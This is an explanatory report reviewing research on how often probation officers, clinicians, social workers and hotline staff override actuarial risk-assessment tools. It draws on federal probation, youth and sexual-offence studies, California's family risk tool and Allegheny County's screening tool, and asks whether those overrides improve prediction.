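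Adding the new items improved prediction only slightly, raising the AUC for violent arrests (including domestic violence) from 0.80 to 0.82 in the validation sample. The original tool already ranked people fairly well by their risk of violence, even though few of its points were about violence. Officers who believed it ignored violence were probably correcting a smaller flaw than they thought.

The new items matter more for how officers supervise people. In *Federal Probation* (2016), the courts' own journal, VanBenschoten and colleagues describe how a working group combined the four general risk levels with three categories of violence risk. The 12 combinations fall into five colour bands. People at low/moderate general risk in the lowest violence category had a 23% rate of any new arrest and a 2% rate of violent arrest, which put them in the green band. Those at the same general risk level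 but in the highest violence category had rates of 42% and 16%, which put them two bands higher, in orange. Under the old system, an officer would have needed an override to separate these two groups.

Hall's case would still be difficult. The new section counts a history of threatening people only if it led to an arrest, and his neighbour's report of threats is not an arrest.

The four policy grounds remained in force after the change, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' 2018 overview. An officer could therefore still raise someone's risk band for persistent violence even if the new section had already raised it for the same reason.

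The rule for sexual offences also changed. Cohen and colleagues report that officers used to start people with these offences at the high supervision level, but must now wait for a thorough background investigation before assigning a level. The change followed research showing that the PCRA could predict general and violent recidivism in this group, and that many people in it had fewer new arrests than the rest of the caseload.

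The rules still treat some offences differently. In March 2020, the courts extended low-risk supervision to certain people with PCRA scores of 6 or 7. The *Low/Moderate Risk Policy Change White Paper* (2023), also from the Administrative Office, lists the conditions, one of which excludes anyone convicted of a sexual offence. This exclusion works much like a policy override, since two people with the same score can be supervised differently because of their offence, but no officer has to record a change of level.

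No published study has tested whether overrides work better under the new system. The white paper excluded everyone with an override to compare the bands more clearly. The research list on the Administrative Office's *Post Conviction Risk Assessment* page ends with the 2020 override study, whose data stop in July 2017. The federal results therefore describe officers overriding an older tool, under a sexual-offence rule that has since changed.

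A more recent study from one federal district, published in *Federal Probation* (U.S. Courts, 2024), examined a different way of using what officers know. Officers regularly rated changing risks on a structured form called the DRAOR. For people in the red band, the highest, these ratings improved on updated PCRA scores and helped identify who was most likely to have a new arrest or charge in the following month.

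## Do overrides work better with young people or with sexual offending?

In most studies of young people or people who have committed sexual offences, the final risk level after overrides predicted recidivism worse than the original level. Practitioners often justify overriding a general risk score by arguing that young people change quickly, or that a tool designed to predict any new offence may miss the risk of a sexual one. Both arguments contain some truth. The clearest sign that judgement helped comes from a study of violence by young people, in which trained researchers, rather than probation officers, made the ratings.

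### What a general score might miss

Sinclair (2011), in *Community Supervision of Adolescents who Commit a Sexual Offence*, a master's thesis on probation in Ontario, notes that adolescents are still maturing and are more influenced by school, family and community than adults are. A score can therefore go out of date quickly. Supporters of overrides also want to let staff use facts that the form leaves out. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, gives two examples, a young person's manner towards officials and a history of abuse by parents.

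Most of the youth studies used the YLS/CMI, the youth version of the Level of Service tools, which has 42 items in eight domains. A total of 0 to 8 is low risk, 9 to 22 moderate, 23 to 34 high and 35 or more very high. As with the adult versions, staff can rescore the form when circumstances change instead of overriding the result, and some researchers suggest rescoring as often as every six months.

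The argument about sexual offending has more support. *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2007) pooled 577 findings from 79 samples and found that tools designed for a particular outcome predicted that outcome best. The YLS/CMI was designed to predict recidivism in general, and its record on sexual recidivism is mixed. Sinclair cites a meta-analysis that found only two studies of how well it predicts sexual recidivism, with a weak average correlation of 0.20, and a study by Viljoen and colleagues (2009) in which the score did not predict new sexual offences.

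Sinclair also surveyed Ontario's youth probation officers, but only 32 of 384 took part, so their views may not be typical. Of those who replied, 43% considered the YLS/CMI "not at all" useful for assessing young people with sexual offences, and another 33% considered it only somewhat useful. But the officers overestimated how many of these young people would commit another sexual offence, expecting 28% on average when the rate was about 12% in the studies Sinclair cites. They also underestimated how many would commit some other offence, the outcome the tool was designed to predict, expecting 25% on average when the rate was about 42%. When Sinclair asked them which of 15 characteristics were linked to sexual recidivism, they were right 57% of the time, not much better than guessing.

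### Young people

Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdóttir (2016), in *Predictive validity of the youth level of service/case management inventory with youth*, studied 204 young people with sexual offences and 185 with other offences. Probation officers overrode the risk level for 74.0% of the first group and 41.6% of the second, and every override raised it. The overrides made predictions of violent, non-violent and sexual recidivism less accurate in both groups. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, a review for risk assessors, notes that accuracy fell most for sexual recidivism, presumably the outcome that worried officers most.

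Sinclair's thesis shows how much officers changed these young people's risk levels. It has no recidivism data, but its numbers are so close to those in the 2016 article that the two almost certainly share a sample. The averages below count low risk as 1 and very high risk as 4.

| | Sexual offence (213 people) | Other offence (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| Average original level | 1.34 | 1.59 |
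| Share with an override | 72% | 41% |
| Average rise when overridden | 1.6 levels | 1.1 levels |
| Average final level | 2.53 | 2.04 |

Overrides moved the average risk level of young people with sexual offences from below the other group's to above it. Only seven of the 213 had scored high, but 107 were rated high after overrides. Sinclair argues that this reversal should not have happened, because young people with sexual offences are less likely to reoffend overall, even counting new sexual offences. Officers may also have been reacting to the seriousness of the offence, which is different from the chance of another one.

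Some of the fall in accuracy was probably unavoidable, as it was with the federal overrides for sexual offences. Schmidt and colleagues report the fall for the young people who had an override, and about two thirds of those in the sexual-offence group ended up with the same rating, high, which could not rank them against each other.

Staff in Ohio used overrides much less, changing only about 7% of risk levels. McCafferty studied the disposition version of the Ohio Youth Assessment System in the statewide sample of 11,008 young people, and the fall in accuracy after overrides was not statistically significant. Because staff changed so few levels, this is weak evidence that the changes were right.

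Papp, Campbell and Miller, in *Validation and examination of the Ohio Youth Assessment System*, tested the same tool on 3,235 young people from one large county court in the Midwest. The tool predicted general recidivism better for those with sexual offences than for the rest, and it also predicted sexual recidivism. This weakens the case for treating sexual offences as an exception, at least with this tool. In this study, overrides significantly reduced the tool's ability to predict new court petitions and adjudications, which are the youth court's versions of charges and convictions. Some of these young people may also be in McCafferty's sample, so the two results may not be independent.

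In Scotland, Vaswani and Merone examined more than 1,100 YLS/CMI assessments. *The Use of the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (2014), a University of Strathclyde briefing on the research, reports that the tool predicted reoffending well for both sexes but poorly for people outside its intended age range of 12 to 17. Accuracy often fell when practitioners used the override, but the briefing's summary gives no figures for how much.

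In the Quebec youth study by Parent and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy was slightly higher after overrides. Youth workers overrode 200 of 597 risk levels, raising 181 and lowering 19, usually by one level. The AUC rose by 0.005 to 0.046, depending on the type of recidivism and the length of follow-up. None of these gains was statistically significant, but they don't fit the idea that frequent overrides always reduce accuracy.

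The YLS/CMI predicted poorly in Quebec, which left overrides more room to improve on it. Among young people without an override, its AUC was below 0.58 for every outcome. Parent and colleagues suspect that the two-day in-house training was part of the reason. A senior manager told them that staff had used overrides to adjust how intensively they worked with a young person, so some overrides were never meant as forecasts. Workers were more likely to raise the risk level of Black young people than of white young people with the same original level, though the association was weak.

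### Sexual offending and the Static-99

Staff should have less to correct when a tool is designed for sexual offending. The best known of these tools is the Static-99, which Karl Hanson and David Thornton published in 1999. An assessor scores ten items from the case file, such as previous sexual offences and whether any victim was unrelated to the offender. The total is out of 12, and a score of 3 originally meant a 12% chance of a new sexual offence within five years. The Static-99R is a revised version, and the Static-2002R is a closely related tool.

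Nearly all the items in the Static-99 concern the past, so a man's score barely changes if he completes treatment or starts to deteriorate. According to *Utilization and implications of the Static-99 in practice* (Storey and colleagues, 2012), the tool's guidance advises against adjusting scores, even for a man with a low score whose offences were very violent. But it allows adjustments based on tested risk factors, such as those in the STABLE-2007, a separate scale of changeable characteristics.

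Storey and colleagues followed 100 men who had completed outpatient treatment. Clinicians had overridden the Static-99 in 30 of the 91 cases with enough information to tell, raising the risk rating for 17 men and lowering it for 13. The researchers measured accuracy with a hazard ratio, which here is the factor by which the rate of new sexual offences rises with each step up in risk category. It was 1.87 for the clinicians' original ratings and 1.62 after the overrides.

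The sample is too small to support firm conclusions from that difference. Only 18% of the men came to police attention for a new sexual offence, and the margin of error for the original hazard ratio ran from 1.18 to 2.95. Clinicians made most of the overrides without completing the clinic's own scale of changeable risk factors, so the study mainly tested unstructured adjustments. Storey and colleagues cite earlier research in which accuracy improved when officers based their adjustments on a second risk tool.

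The most widely cited evidence against adjusting these scores is a 2009 meta-analysis by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon. Their 2007 version had left out adjusted scores because too few studies had examined them. The 2009 version covered 118 samples and 45,398 people, but only three studies compared adjusted with unadjusted scores. Sinclair reports that the adjusted scores were less accurate in all three, whether the outcome was sexual, violent or any recidivism.

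All three studies agree, but three is a small number. One tested the Ontario version of the Level of Service Inventory, and its co-author Lina Guzzo also worked on the 2012 Ontario article by Wormith and colleagues, so it may add little to the Ontario evidence. Hanson, who helped create the Static-99, led another. *Years of Predicting Dangerously*, a later review for evaluators in sexually violent predator cases, found five studies and concludes from them that adjustments did not improve accuracy and often reduced it. In these cases, a court can detain someone indefinitely after their sentence ends. The five studies probably include some or all of the earlier three.

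Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* describes research by Duwe and Rocque (2018), who compared the Static-99R with Minnesota's own tool, the MnSOST-3, in a sample of 650 people. Helmus summarises the results on professional judgement for 441 people released from prison in 2012. A committee of the prison warden, a police representative, a treatment professional, a caseworker and a victim services professional assigned each person a risk level. The MnSOST-3 level was strongly related to new arrests for sexual offences, whereas the committee's level had little or no relationship with them.

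Overrides may have a poor record partly because assessors disagree about when to use them. Helmus cites a study by Hanson and colleagues in which agreement about overrides was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If assessors cannot agree on which cases are exceptions, many of their overrides must be wrong.

Assessors also tend to give too much weight to facts that seem important. Helmus often sees reports in which assessors argue that a score is too low because it counts a man's convictions and ignores his other victims. But people convicted of sexual offences typically report two to ten times as many victims as their records show, so having more victims than convictions is normal. In the research behind the Static-2002R, people sentenced for several sexual offences at once were no more likely to reoffend than people sentenced for one. The number of separate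 times a court had sentenced someone predicted reoffending slightly better than the number of charges or convictions. A more recent study linked the number of victims to sexual recidivism, but no one has tested whether counting victims would improve the existing scores.

Helmus, who helped develop the Static-99R, concludes that assessors should never override its scores. She still wants them to consider outside information separately, which could matter a great deal if, for example, a man says he plans to reoffend or has a severe mobility impairment. For more ordinary gaps in what the score covers, she favours adding a second scale. The STABLE-2007 and the Static-99R predict better together than either does alone, though the gain is small.

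### Does the type of new offence matter?

The evidence on sexual recidivism gives little support to the idea that overrides look bad only because researchers counted the wrong outcome. On this view, a general tool may predict any new offence well, but staff are better at spotting the few people who will commit a sexual or violent one. Overrides made predictions of sexual recidivism less accurate among the Ontario young people, in the three studies behind the 2009 result and in Storey's sample. Helmus reports that accuracy also fell in the 2012 study of Ontario adults, both for those convicted of sexual offences and for the rest. But Orton's thesis on the larger Ontario database found a slight, non-significant gain in two of its three offence groups. Sinclair also describes a study in which assessors completed two structured risk tools for young people with sexual offences and then judged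 the risk of another such offence. Their judgements had almost no relationship with whether the young people committed one, and the more confident assessors were no more accurate.

Overrides are more promising for predicting violence. Viljoen and colleagues (2009), who found no link between the YLS/CMI and new sexual offences, followed young people for an average of about seven years after they left a residential programme for sexual offending. Two trained researchers scored the tool from case files and then gave their own professional rating of risk. The rating added useful information to the score when predicting violent recidivism, but not when predicting recidivism overall.

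Sinclair offers several possible reasons why this result differs from the adult studies. Judgement may work better with adolescents, the raters' extensive training may have helped, or they may have benefited from working from files without meeting the young person. Probation officers differ from these raters in training, caseload and responsibility for what happens next. The result suggests that human judgement can improve on the score in predicting violence, but in Schmidt's sample the officers' overrides made those predictions worse.

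Most of the samples are too small to settle the question for sexual recidivism. If 12% of the 204 young people in Schmidt's sexual-offence group committed another sexual offence, that would be about 25 people. An AUC of 0.70 based on 25 reoffenders has a margin of error of about 0.12 in either direction, and with the 18 or so in Storey's sample it would be about 0.14. Because researchers calculate the original and final AUCs for the same people, they can estimate the difference more precisely than either AUC alone, but a loss or gain of a few hundredths could easily be chance.

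Lower rates of recidivism make AUCs harder to estimate precisely. Helmus puts the five-year rate of new sexual offences at about 7% in representative adult samples, and a study of more than 17,000 men in Texas found a rate of 4%. At 7%, researchers would need about 5,500 people to estimate a single AUC of 0.70 with a margin of error of 0.03. The Ontario study had only 1,905 adults, 71 of whom committed new sexual offences.

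## What happened when social workers overrode the California Family Risk Assessment?

Social workers in five California counties overrode the state's family risk tool in only 1.5% of cases. In those cases, the tool's original risk levels predicted further maltreatment better than chance, and the social workers' levels did not. This result comes from 114 families in a single study, and the override rules alone could have produced much of it.

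### From two indices to one recommendation

The California Family Risk Assessment is one of the Structured Decision Making (SDM) tools, which guide child welfare staff through the main decisions in a case. The Children's Research Center, a unit of the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, developed it in 1998. *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems*, a Dutch study that used an adapted version, describes 20 items, ten that form an index of future neglect and ten that form an index of future physical or sexual abuse. The items include the type of maltreatment in the current report and any earlier investigations of the family.

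The social worker who responds to a report fills in the form after reaching a conclusion about the allegation and within 30 days of first meeting the family. California requires the form when a report is substantiated, meaning the social worker found that the maltreatment occurred, or inconclusive, and recommends it even when a report is unfounded. Some items, such as a child's age, are matters of record. Others depend on how the social worker interprets interviews and home visits, so the score already involves judgement before anyone considers an override.

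Each index places the family at low, moderate, high or very high risk, and the higher of the two becomes the original level. This level indicates how likely the family is to come to the agency's attention again for alleged abuse or neglect in the next 12 to 24 months.

The Marshes, an invented family, are a mother and her children, aged one and six. A teacher reports that the older child often arrives at school hungry and unwashed. The agency has investigated the mother once before, also for neglect. The social worker's answers put the family at moderate on the neglect index and low on the abuse index, so its original risk level is moderate.

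The original level is the higher of the two indices, so a family that scores moderate on both gets the same level as a family that scores moderate on one and low on the other. A social worker might reasonably think that two moderate results are worse than one. An override for that reason would use information on the form that the original level left out, whereas many federal overrides counted a scored item twice.

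The recommended response depends on the final level and on a separate safety assessment, which looks for current threats to the child.

| Final level | Home is safe | Safe with a plan | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate | Close | Open a case | Open a case |
| High or very high | Refer to services or open a case | Open a case | Open a case |

A change in risk level therefore affects this recommendation only if the home is safe and the change crosses the line between moderate and high. An override from low to moderate, or from high to very high, does not change it. Such an override can still affect an open case, because SDM policy bases the minimum frequency of contact with the family on the risk level. The Marshes' home is safe, so the recommendation is to close the case.

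### Who can change the level

California has four policy grounds for an override, which concern the seriousness of the incident or the vulnerability of the child. If any one of them applies and a supervisor approves the override, the final risk level becomes very high, whatever the score.

These grounds partly concern how severe the harm would be, rather than how likely it is. Suppose one family has a 10% chance of injuring a baby again, and another has a 30% chance of leaving an older child without meals. If the agency considers the injury five times as serious, the first family has the greater expected harm (0.1 × 5 = 0.5, compared with 0.3). Placing that family at the top risk level might be sensible, but it would count as an error in a study that measures only whether families are reported to the agency again.

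Social workers can use a discretionary override when they believe the score is too low, perhaps because of something the form does not cover. The override can only raise the risk level, and only by one step. The social worker must write down the reasons, and a supervisor must approve the override. The final level is the highest of the original, policy and discretionary levels.

Suppose the Marshes' social worker learns that the grandmother, who cooks for the children most evenings, is about to move away. The social worker can raise the family's risk level from moderate to high, which changes the recommendation from closing the case to referring the family to services or opening a case. She cannot raise the level to very high on her own judgement. If the grandmother were about to move in instead, the social worker could not lower the level at all.

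A social worker can also act on good news about a family by leaving the risk level unchanged but departing from the recommended response. Staff may decline to open a case for a high-risk family if they explain why. One accepted reason is that the family has turned down voluntary help and the agency will not go to court. Another is that community services are already dealing with the family's main problems, in which case the social worker must confirm that an appointment exists and check that the family attends. A study of changed risk levels would miss these overrides, and much of the judgement that staff exercise in families' favour.

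Social workers can first lower a family's risk level at reassessment. They reassess families with open cases at least every six months if the children are at home or have returned there. The reassessment has a single index of ten items. The first four mostly repeat the original form, and the other six cover only what the social worker has observed since the last assessment. A discretionary override can move the level one step up or down, because the social worker is assumed to know the family well after six months or more. Families at high or very high risk keep their cases open, while those at low or moderate risk can leave if no safety threat remains. Lowering a family from high to moderate therefore changes the recommendation from continuing services to ending them. This is probably the most consequential discretionary override in the system, and no one appears to have tested its accuracy.

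The rules for the first assessment are those in force in November 2023. The only study of overrides first appeared in February 2004 and followed families for two years, so their assessments took place no later than early 2002, within about four years of the tool's introduction. The override rules may have been different then, which affects how to read the results.

### Johnson's 114 overrides

*Effectiveness of California's Child Welfare Structured Decision-Making (SDM) Model* (Johnson, 2004) analysed risk assessments for 7,685 families. Among families who had not received effective services, the rate of later maltreatment rose with the score, regardless of race, ethnicity or county size. *The validity and utility of the California Family Risk Assessment* (Johnson, 2011) also examined overrides, but it used the same data, so the two publications count as one test.

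The outcome in the 2011 article was a further substantiated report of abuse or neglect within two years. Johnson's main result for the tool covers 6,543 of the reports, or 85%. The tool predicted better than chance on a range of measures, but far from perfectly. The Dutch researchers cite an AUC of 0.63 for the tool in California, which they considered poor. They chose it anyway because it was short and easy to use, and they knew of nothing suitable that worked better in everyday practice. In *Child abuse/neglect risk assessment under field practice conditions*, Johnson, Clancy and Bastian (2015) assessed the tool by the standards used for medical forecasting models and compared its accuracy with that of models that predict coronary heart disease.

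The tool predicted less accurately (0.63) than the federal PCRA or the Level of Service scores in Ontario, so social workers had more room to improve on it. But they overrode only 114 of the 7,685 risk levels, compared with about one in ten in the federal system and one in seven in Ontario. The requirement to get a supervisor's approval cannot fully explain the difference, since federal officers need it too. California's social workers may have preferred to depart from the recommended response or adjust their answers on the form instead of overriding the risk level.

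Johnson had both the tool's rating and the social worker's own only for the 114 overridden cases. In those cases, the tool's ratings predicted a new substantiation better than chance, but the social workers' ratings did not.

That is weaker evidence than it may seem. Johnson compared each set of ratings with chance, and one set can pass that test while the other narrowly fails even if they differ very little. The margin of error is also wide with only 114 families. For an AUC of 0.63, it would be about 0.13 in either direction if a fifth of the families had a new substantiation, and about 0.10 even if half did.

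A more basic problem is that, under the current rules for a first assessment, discretionary overrides cannot change how overridden families rank against one another. They raise each family by one level, from low to moderate, moderate to high, or high to very high. Policy overrides put every family they apply to at very high, which removes any ranking among them, much like the federal overrides for sexual offences.

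In an invented example, 24 of 114 overridden families have a new substantiation: 2 of the 30 originally rated low risk, 10 of the 48 rated moderate and 12 of the 36 rated high. The AUC of the original risk levels is 0.66.

| Type of override | AUC of final levels |
|---|---|
| All discretionary, up one level | 0.66 |
| Half discretionary, half policy (at each original level) | 0.57 |
| All policy, to very high | 0.50 |

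The margin of error for the first two of these AUCs is about 0.13. In the mixed case, a researcher would find that the original levels were better than chance (0.66) and the final levels were not (0.57). Johnson found the same pattern, but here the social workers' own judgement did not affect the ranking, and the whole loss comes from a rule that assigns certain families to the top risk level.

By the same reasoning, the tool and the social workers in California would have had identical AUCs if all 114 overrides had been discretionary and had raised the level by one step. Any real difference in ranking must have come from policy overrides or from looser rules that let staff lower a level or move it more than one step. A measure with a cutoff, such as between moderate and high, could also show a difference.

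Johnson's result is evidence against social workers' judgement if they could freely raise or lower risk levels, because they could then have ranked two families in the wrong order. But if most of the changes were policy overrides, the result is mainly about the policy. It is therefore risky to cite these 114 cases as proof that social workers are poor judges of risk.

Whichever explanation is right, there were too few overrides to have much effect on accuracy across the whole caseload. If overrides were equally likely for families with and without a new substantiation, about 97% of the pairs compared to calculate the AUC would contain no overridden family.

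### Evidence since Johnson

The current form is based on research into how families' characteristics relate to later reports, investigations, substantiations and placements. With each risk assessment, social workers also answer supplemental questions about matters that may be related to later harm. The answers do not count towards the score, but researchers use them when they validate the tool every five to seven years, so what staff notice can inform later versions. If help from relatives turned out to predict fewer substantiations, for example, it could become a scored item, and the Marshes' social worker would no longer need an override to take account of the grandmother.

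There is evidence that the tool leaves out useful information. In 2016, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein began work on a model that computes a risk score from California's child protection records. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *California Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model Proof of Concept*, the model was more accurate than the SDM risk levels at identifying children who would have chronic or intensive involvement with the child welfare system. It used only the agency's records, so a better forecast was possible without new facts about the families. The comparison did not test whether a social worker could make the same improvement by reading a case file.

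No later study appears to have compared original and final risk levels on the California tool or related tools elsewhere. The Dutch and Australian work is about the instrument itself. The Dutch researchers adapted the wording of some items, for example widening "prior investigations" to include earlier help and reports. Brian Jenkins and Clare Tilbury evaluated the racial equity of Queensland's family risk assessment in 2024.

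A proper test would compare families whose risk level a social worker raised with families who had the same original level and no override, as the first federal study did. It would need far more than 114 cases. Suppose 15% of moderate-risk families and 30% of high-risk families have a new substantiation. Raising a group from moderate to high would then improve the forecast, as measured by the Brier score, only if the group's own rate was above 22.5%. Even if all 114 overrides had been from moderate to high and the observed rate had been exactly 22.5%, the margin of error would have run from about 15% to 30%, so the group's true rate could have matched that of either moderate-risk or high-risk families.

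Narrowing the margin to three percentage points would take about 750 such overrides. If staff overrode 1.5% of levels, always from moderate to high, reaching 750 would take about 50,000 assessments. The actual number would be higher because staff also override other levels.

California could probably assemble a sample of that size now. The California Department of Social Services' *All County Information Notice No. I-62-16* (2016) announced that every county would use the SDM tools from July 2016, and refers to a yearly management report that combines the counties' data. The assessment form distinguishes the original level from any policy or discretionary override, so researchers could test the agency's rules separately from the social workers' judgement. They would also need to link each assessment to later reports on the same family, as Johnson did for five counties.

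## Can child abuse hotline staff tell when a computed score is wrong?

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, spent more than a year using a risk tool that displayed many wrong scores because of a computer fault. They did not know about the fault, yet they screened in most high-risk families even when the displayed score was too low. This is some of the most favourable evidence for human judgement in the research on overrides. But it does not prove that staff recognised the errors, and the tool alone would probably have predicted slightly better if it had worked properly.

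Hotline staff decide whether to screen in a report, which means accepting it for investigation. They override the tool when they don't take the action it recommends. Unlike California's social workers, they have no risk level to change.

### How the Allegheny tool works

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Without anyone filling in a form, the tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 using county records on the people named in the report, such as earlier child welfare cases, time in jail and use of mental health services. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) explain in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the score predicts how likely a court is to order a child's removal from home within two years if staff screen in the report.

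The first version, which most of the studies cover, also predicted how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if staff screened the report out. Each child had a removal score and a re-report score, and staff saw only the highest score for any child in the family. A removal score of 18 or more also triggered a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but staff could still screen out the report if a supervisor approved.

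The Nolans, an invented family, are a mother and two children, aged four and nine. A neighbour reports that the children were alone in the house overnight. The older child has a removal score of 11 and a re-report score of 14. The younger child has a removal score of 18 and a re-report score of 16. The screen displays 18 and a mandatory flag.

The score does not take account of what the caller said. Staff consider that themselves, and they can look up the family's records in the county database. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how a call screener gathers the facts and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then sees the score and makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, including bodily injury and sexual abuse, so staff can choose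 whether to investigate mainly in reports of neglect and similar concerns.

### The faulty scores

The fault made the computer read some entries in the county's records as zero. If the computer missed the younger Nolan child's earlier stay in foster care, for example, that child's scores might fall to 13 and 12. The screen would then display 14, the older child's re-report score, with no flag. Staff could still see the foster care record in the database.

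*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with scores recalculated from corrected records. A "correct" score here is the one the tool should have displayed, which may still be a poor forecast for a particular family.

The researchers first checked whether staff used the tool. Staff screened in about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among families whose correct score warranted a flag, the share screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

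The main test compared reports with similar displayed scores. Among those with displayed scores between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the reports whose scores were too low and around 30% of the others. The two shares would have been the same if staff had followed only the displayed score. Among reports that should have had a flag, staff screened in about the same share whatever the screen displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

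Staff adjusted much less for scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. The difference may be due to chance, because very few reports were flagged by mistake.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova published the number of reports with each kind of error in a later version of the study, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. That version covers 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017.

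| Mandatory flag | Score too low | Score correct | Score too high | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not needed, not displayed | 3,820 | 1,730 | 2,506 | 8,056 |
| Needed but missing | 1,682 | 223 | 53 | 1,958 |
| Needed and displayed | 333 | 498 | 60 | 891 |
| Displayed by mistake | 1 | 7 | 33 | 41 |

Only 22% of the displayed scores were exactly right, although about 90% were within five points. The flags were much less reliable, and more than two thirds of the reports that needed a flag did not have one. Mistaken flags were rare, and a rate of 57% based on 41 reports would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

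### Did staff notice the errors?

A screener who never looked at the score could have produced the same pattern. The Nolans' screener, for example, might recommend an investigation simply because a four-year-old was alone overnight. The fault often hid a family's history from the tool, but staff could still read it. Suppose they ignore the score and screen in 60% of families with long histories and 30% of the rest. Among families with a displayed score of 12, those with long histories are the most likely to have been scored too low, so staff will seem to correct errors they never noticed.

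The families with wrong scores also seem to have differed in other ways. Fogliato and colleagues compared reports with the same correct score, adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the call screener. The odds of staff screening in a report were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. If staff had only been correcting for the error, the odds would have been the same. The researchers could also partly predict the errors from the features of a case, so the errors were not random.

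Changes to case records may explain some of the result. The correct scores were calculated later, and records change as a case develops. For example, the county may name a different adult as the person responsible for the maltreatment. An investigation could therefore add to a family's record and raise its recalculated score, so some reports might count as "scored too low" partly because staff had screened them in. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes were unlikely to affect scores much, but neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault to check.

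There is better evidence that staff chose the right families to investigate. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators work in separate offices and do not see the score, so they were not just agreeing with it. But this outcome exists only for families that staff screened in, so it can't show whether staff were right to turn other families away.

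The 41 mistaken flags suggest that staff sometimes followed the tool when they should not have. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that a mistaken flag more than doubled the odds of an investigation, and the investigations that followed seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that staff had coped with the fault because many of them had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested this idea in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had worked both with and without the tool, to 16 junior screeners, who had started after its introduction, and 49 temporary screeners.

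In reports without a flag, all three groups were 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to screen in a report if its displayed score was too low than if it was correct. Experience without the tool therefore does not seem to explain the result, but it did affect how much staff relied on the score. Each extra point raised the chance of screening in by about 0.8 percentage points for senior staff and 1.1 for junior staff. Senior staff also screened in more reports overall, though supervisors may have given them harder cases.

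Across all screeners, calls with scores that were too low were 12 percentage points more likely to be screened in. Ten extra points on the displayed score were associated with about the same increase, although few errors were larger than five points. Such a large adjustment is another sign that staff were responding to something about these families besides the error.

### Staff compared with a working score

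While the studies of the fault compare staff decisions with a broken tool, Cheng and colleagues asked how staff would have compared with a working one. They used the correct scores for children reported between August 2016 and May 2018, and assumed that the county had screened in every child with a score of 15 or more and screened out everyone else.

By this standard, staff departed from the score for more than a third of children, far more often than staff overrode the risk levels in Ontario, the federal system or California. But the researchers chose the cutoff of 15 themselves, and because of the fault, staff had often seen a different number. Cheng and colleagues say the wrong scores ended in December 2017, whereas Cheng and Chouldechova say the fault was repaired in February 2019. The mandatory flag is a clearer test because it is an official recommendation. Supervisors screened out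 21% of the children who had this flag.

Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. A decision to screen out was accurate if neither happened. The score alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for staff who had the tool. Before the tool was introduced, staff were right for 49.7% of children, and the score would have been right for 55.2%.

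This is the closest the hotline research comes to comparing an original level with a final one, and it favours the score, as most of the recidivism studies do. But the measure is crude, because screening out every child would probably have been more than 51% accurate. That would be true as long as fewer than 49% of the children had either of the two outcomes. The decision to investigate also makes removal more likely, which affects the result.

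Staff were not trying to predict these outcomes either. In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors, who mostly looked for immediate danger, such as a lack of food in the house or a parent using drugs. Several said a second report was poor evidence of maltreatment, since separated parents sometimes report each other out of spite. The tool's designers dropped the re-report model in 2018.

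### Racial differences

Cheng and colleagues found that the gap between Black and white children was much smaller under staff decisions than it would have been under the score alone.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Correct score alone, cutoff of 15 | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20.0 |
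| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |

Staff overrode the score to screen out 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children, and to screen in 13.1% of all Black children and 19.5% of all white children. The gap between Black and white screen-in rates was larger under the score alone than under staff decisions at every cutoff from 10 upwards, though a cutoff of 15 produced one of the largest gaps.

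Some staff said they deliberately adjusted for bias in who gets reported, while others said they paid no attention to race. Many thought the tool overestimated the risk for families with long records of contact with public services. Black families in the county tend to have more of this contact, so adjusting for it would narrow the racial gap even if staff never considered race. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions, because the groups may differ in the share of children who need help.

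The fault also created a misleading sign of racial bias. Cheng and Chouldechova found that, at the same displayed score, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child than one about a white child. But scores for white children were more often too high, and the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the direction of the error. Checking overrides for bias by comparing people with the same score can therefore mislead unless the score is equally accurate for both groups.

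Rittenhouse and two colleagues who built the tool, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, tested whether giving staff the score changed the racial gap in screening. They compared 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that staff could choose whether to screen in. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in reports about Black children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterwards, and the gap in removals within three months roughly halved. Fogliato and colleagues, who studied a shorter period, found a nine-point gap in screening both before and after.

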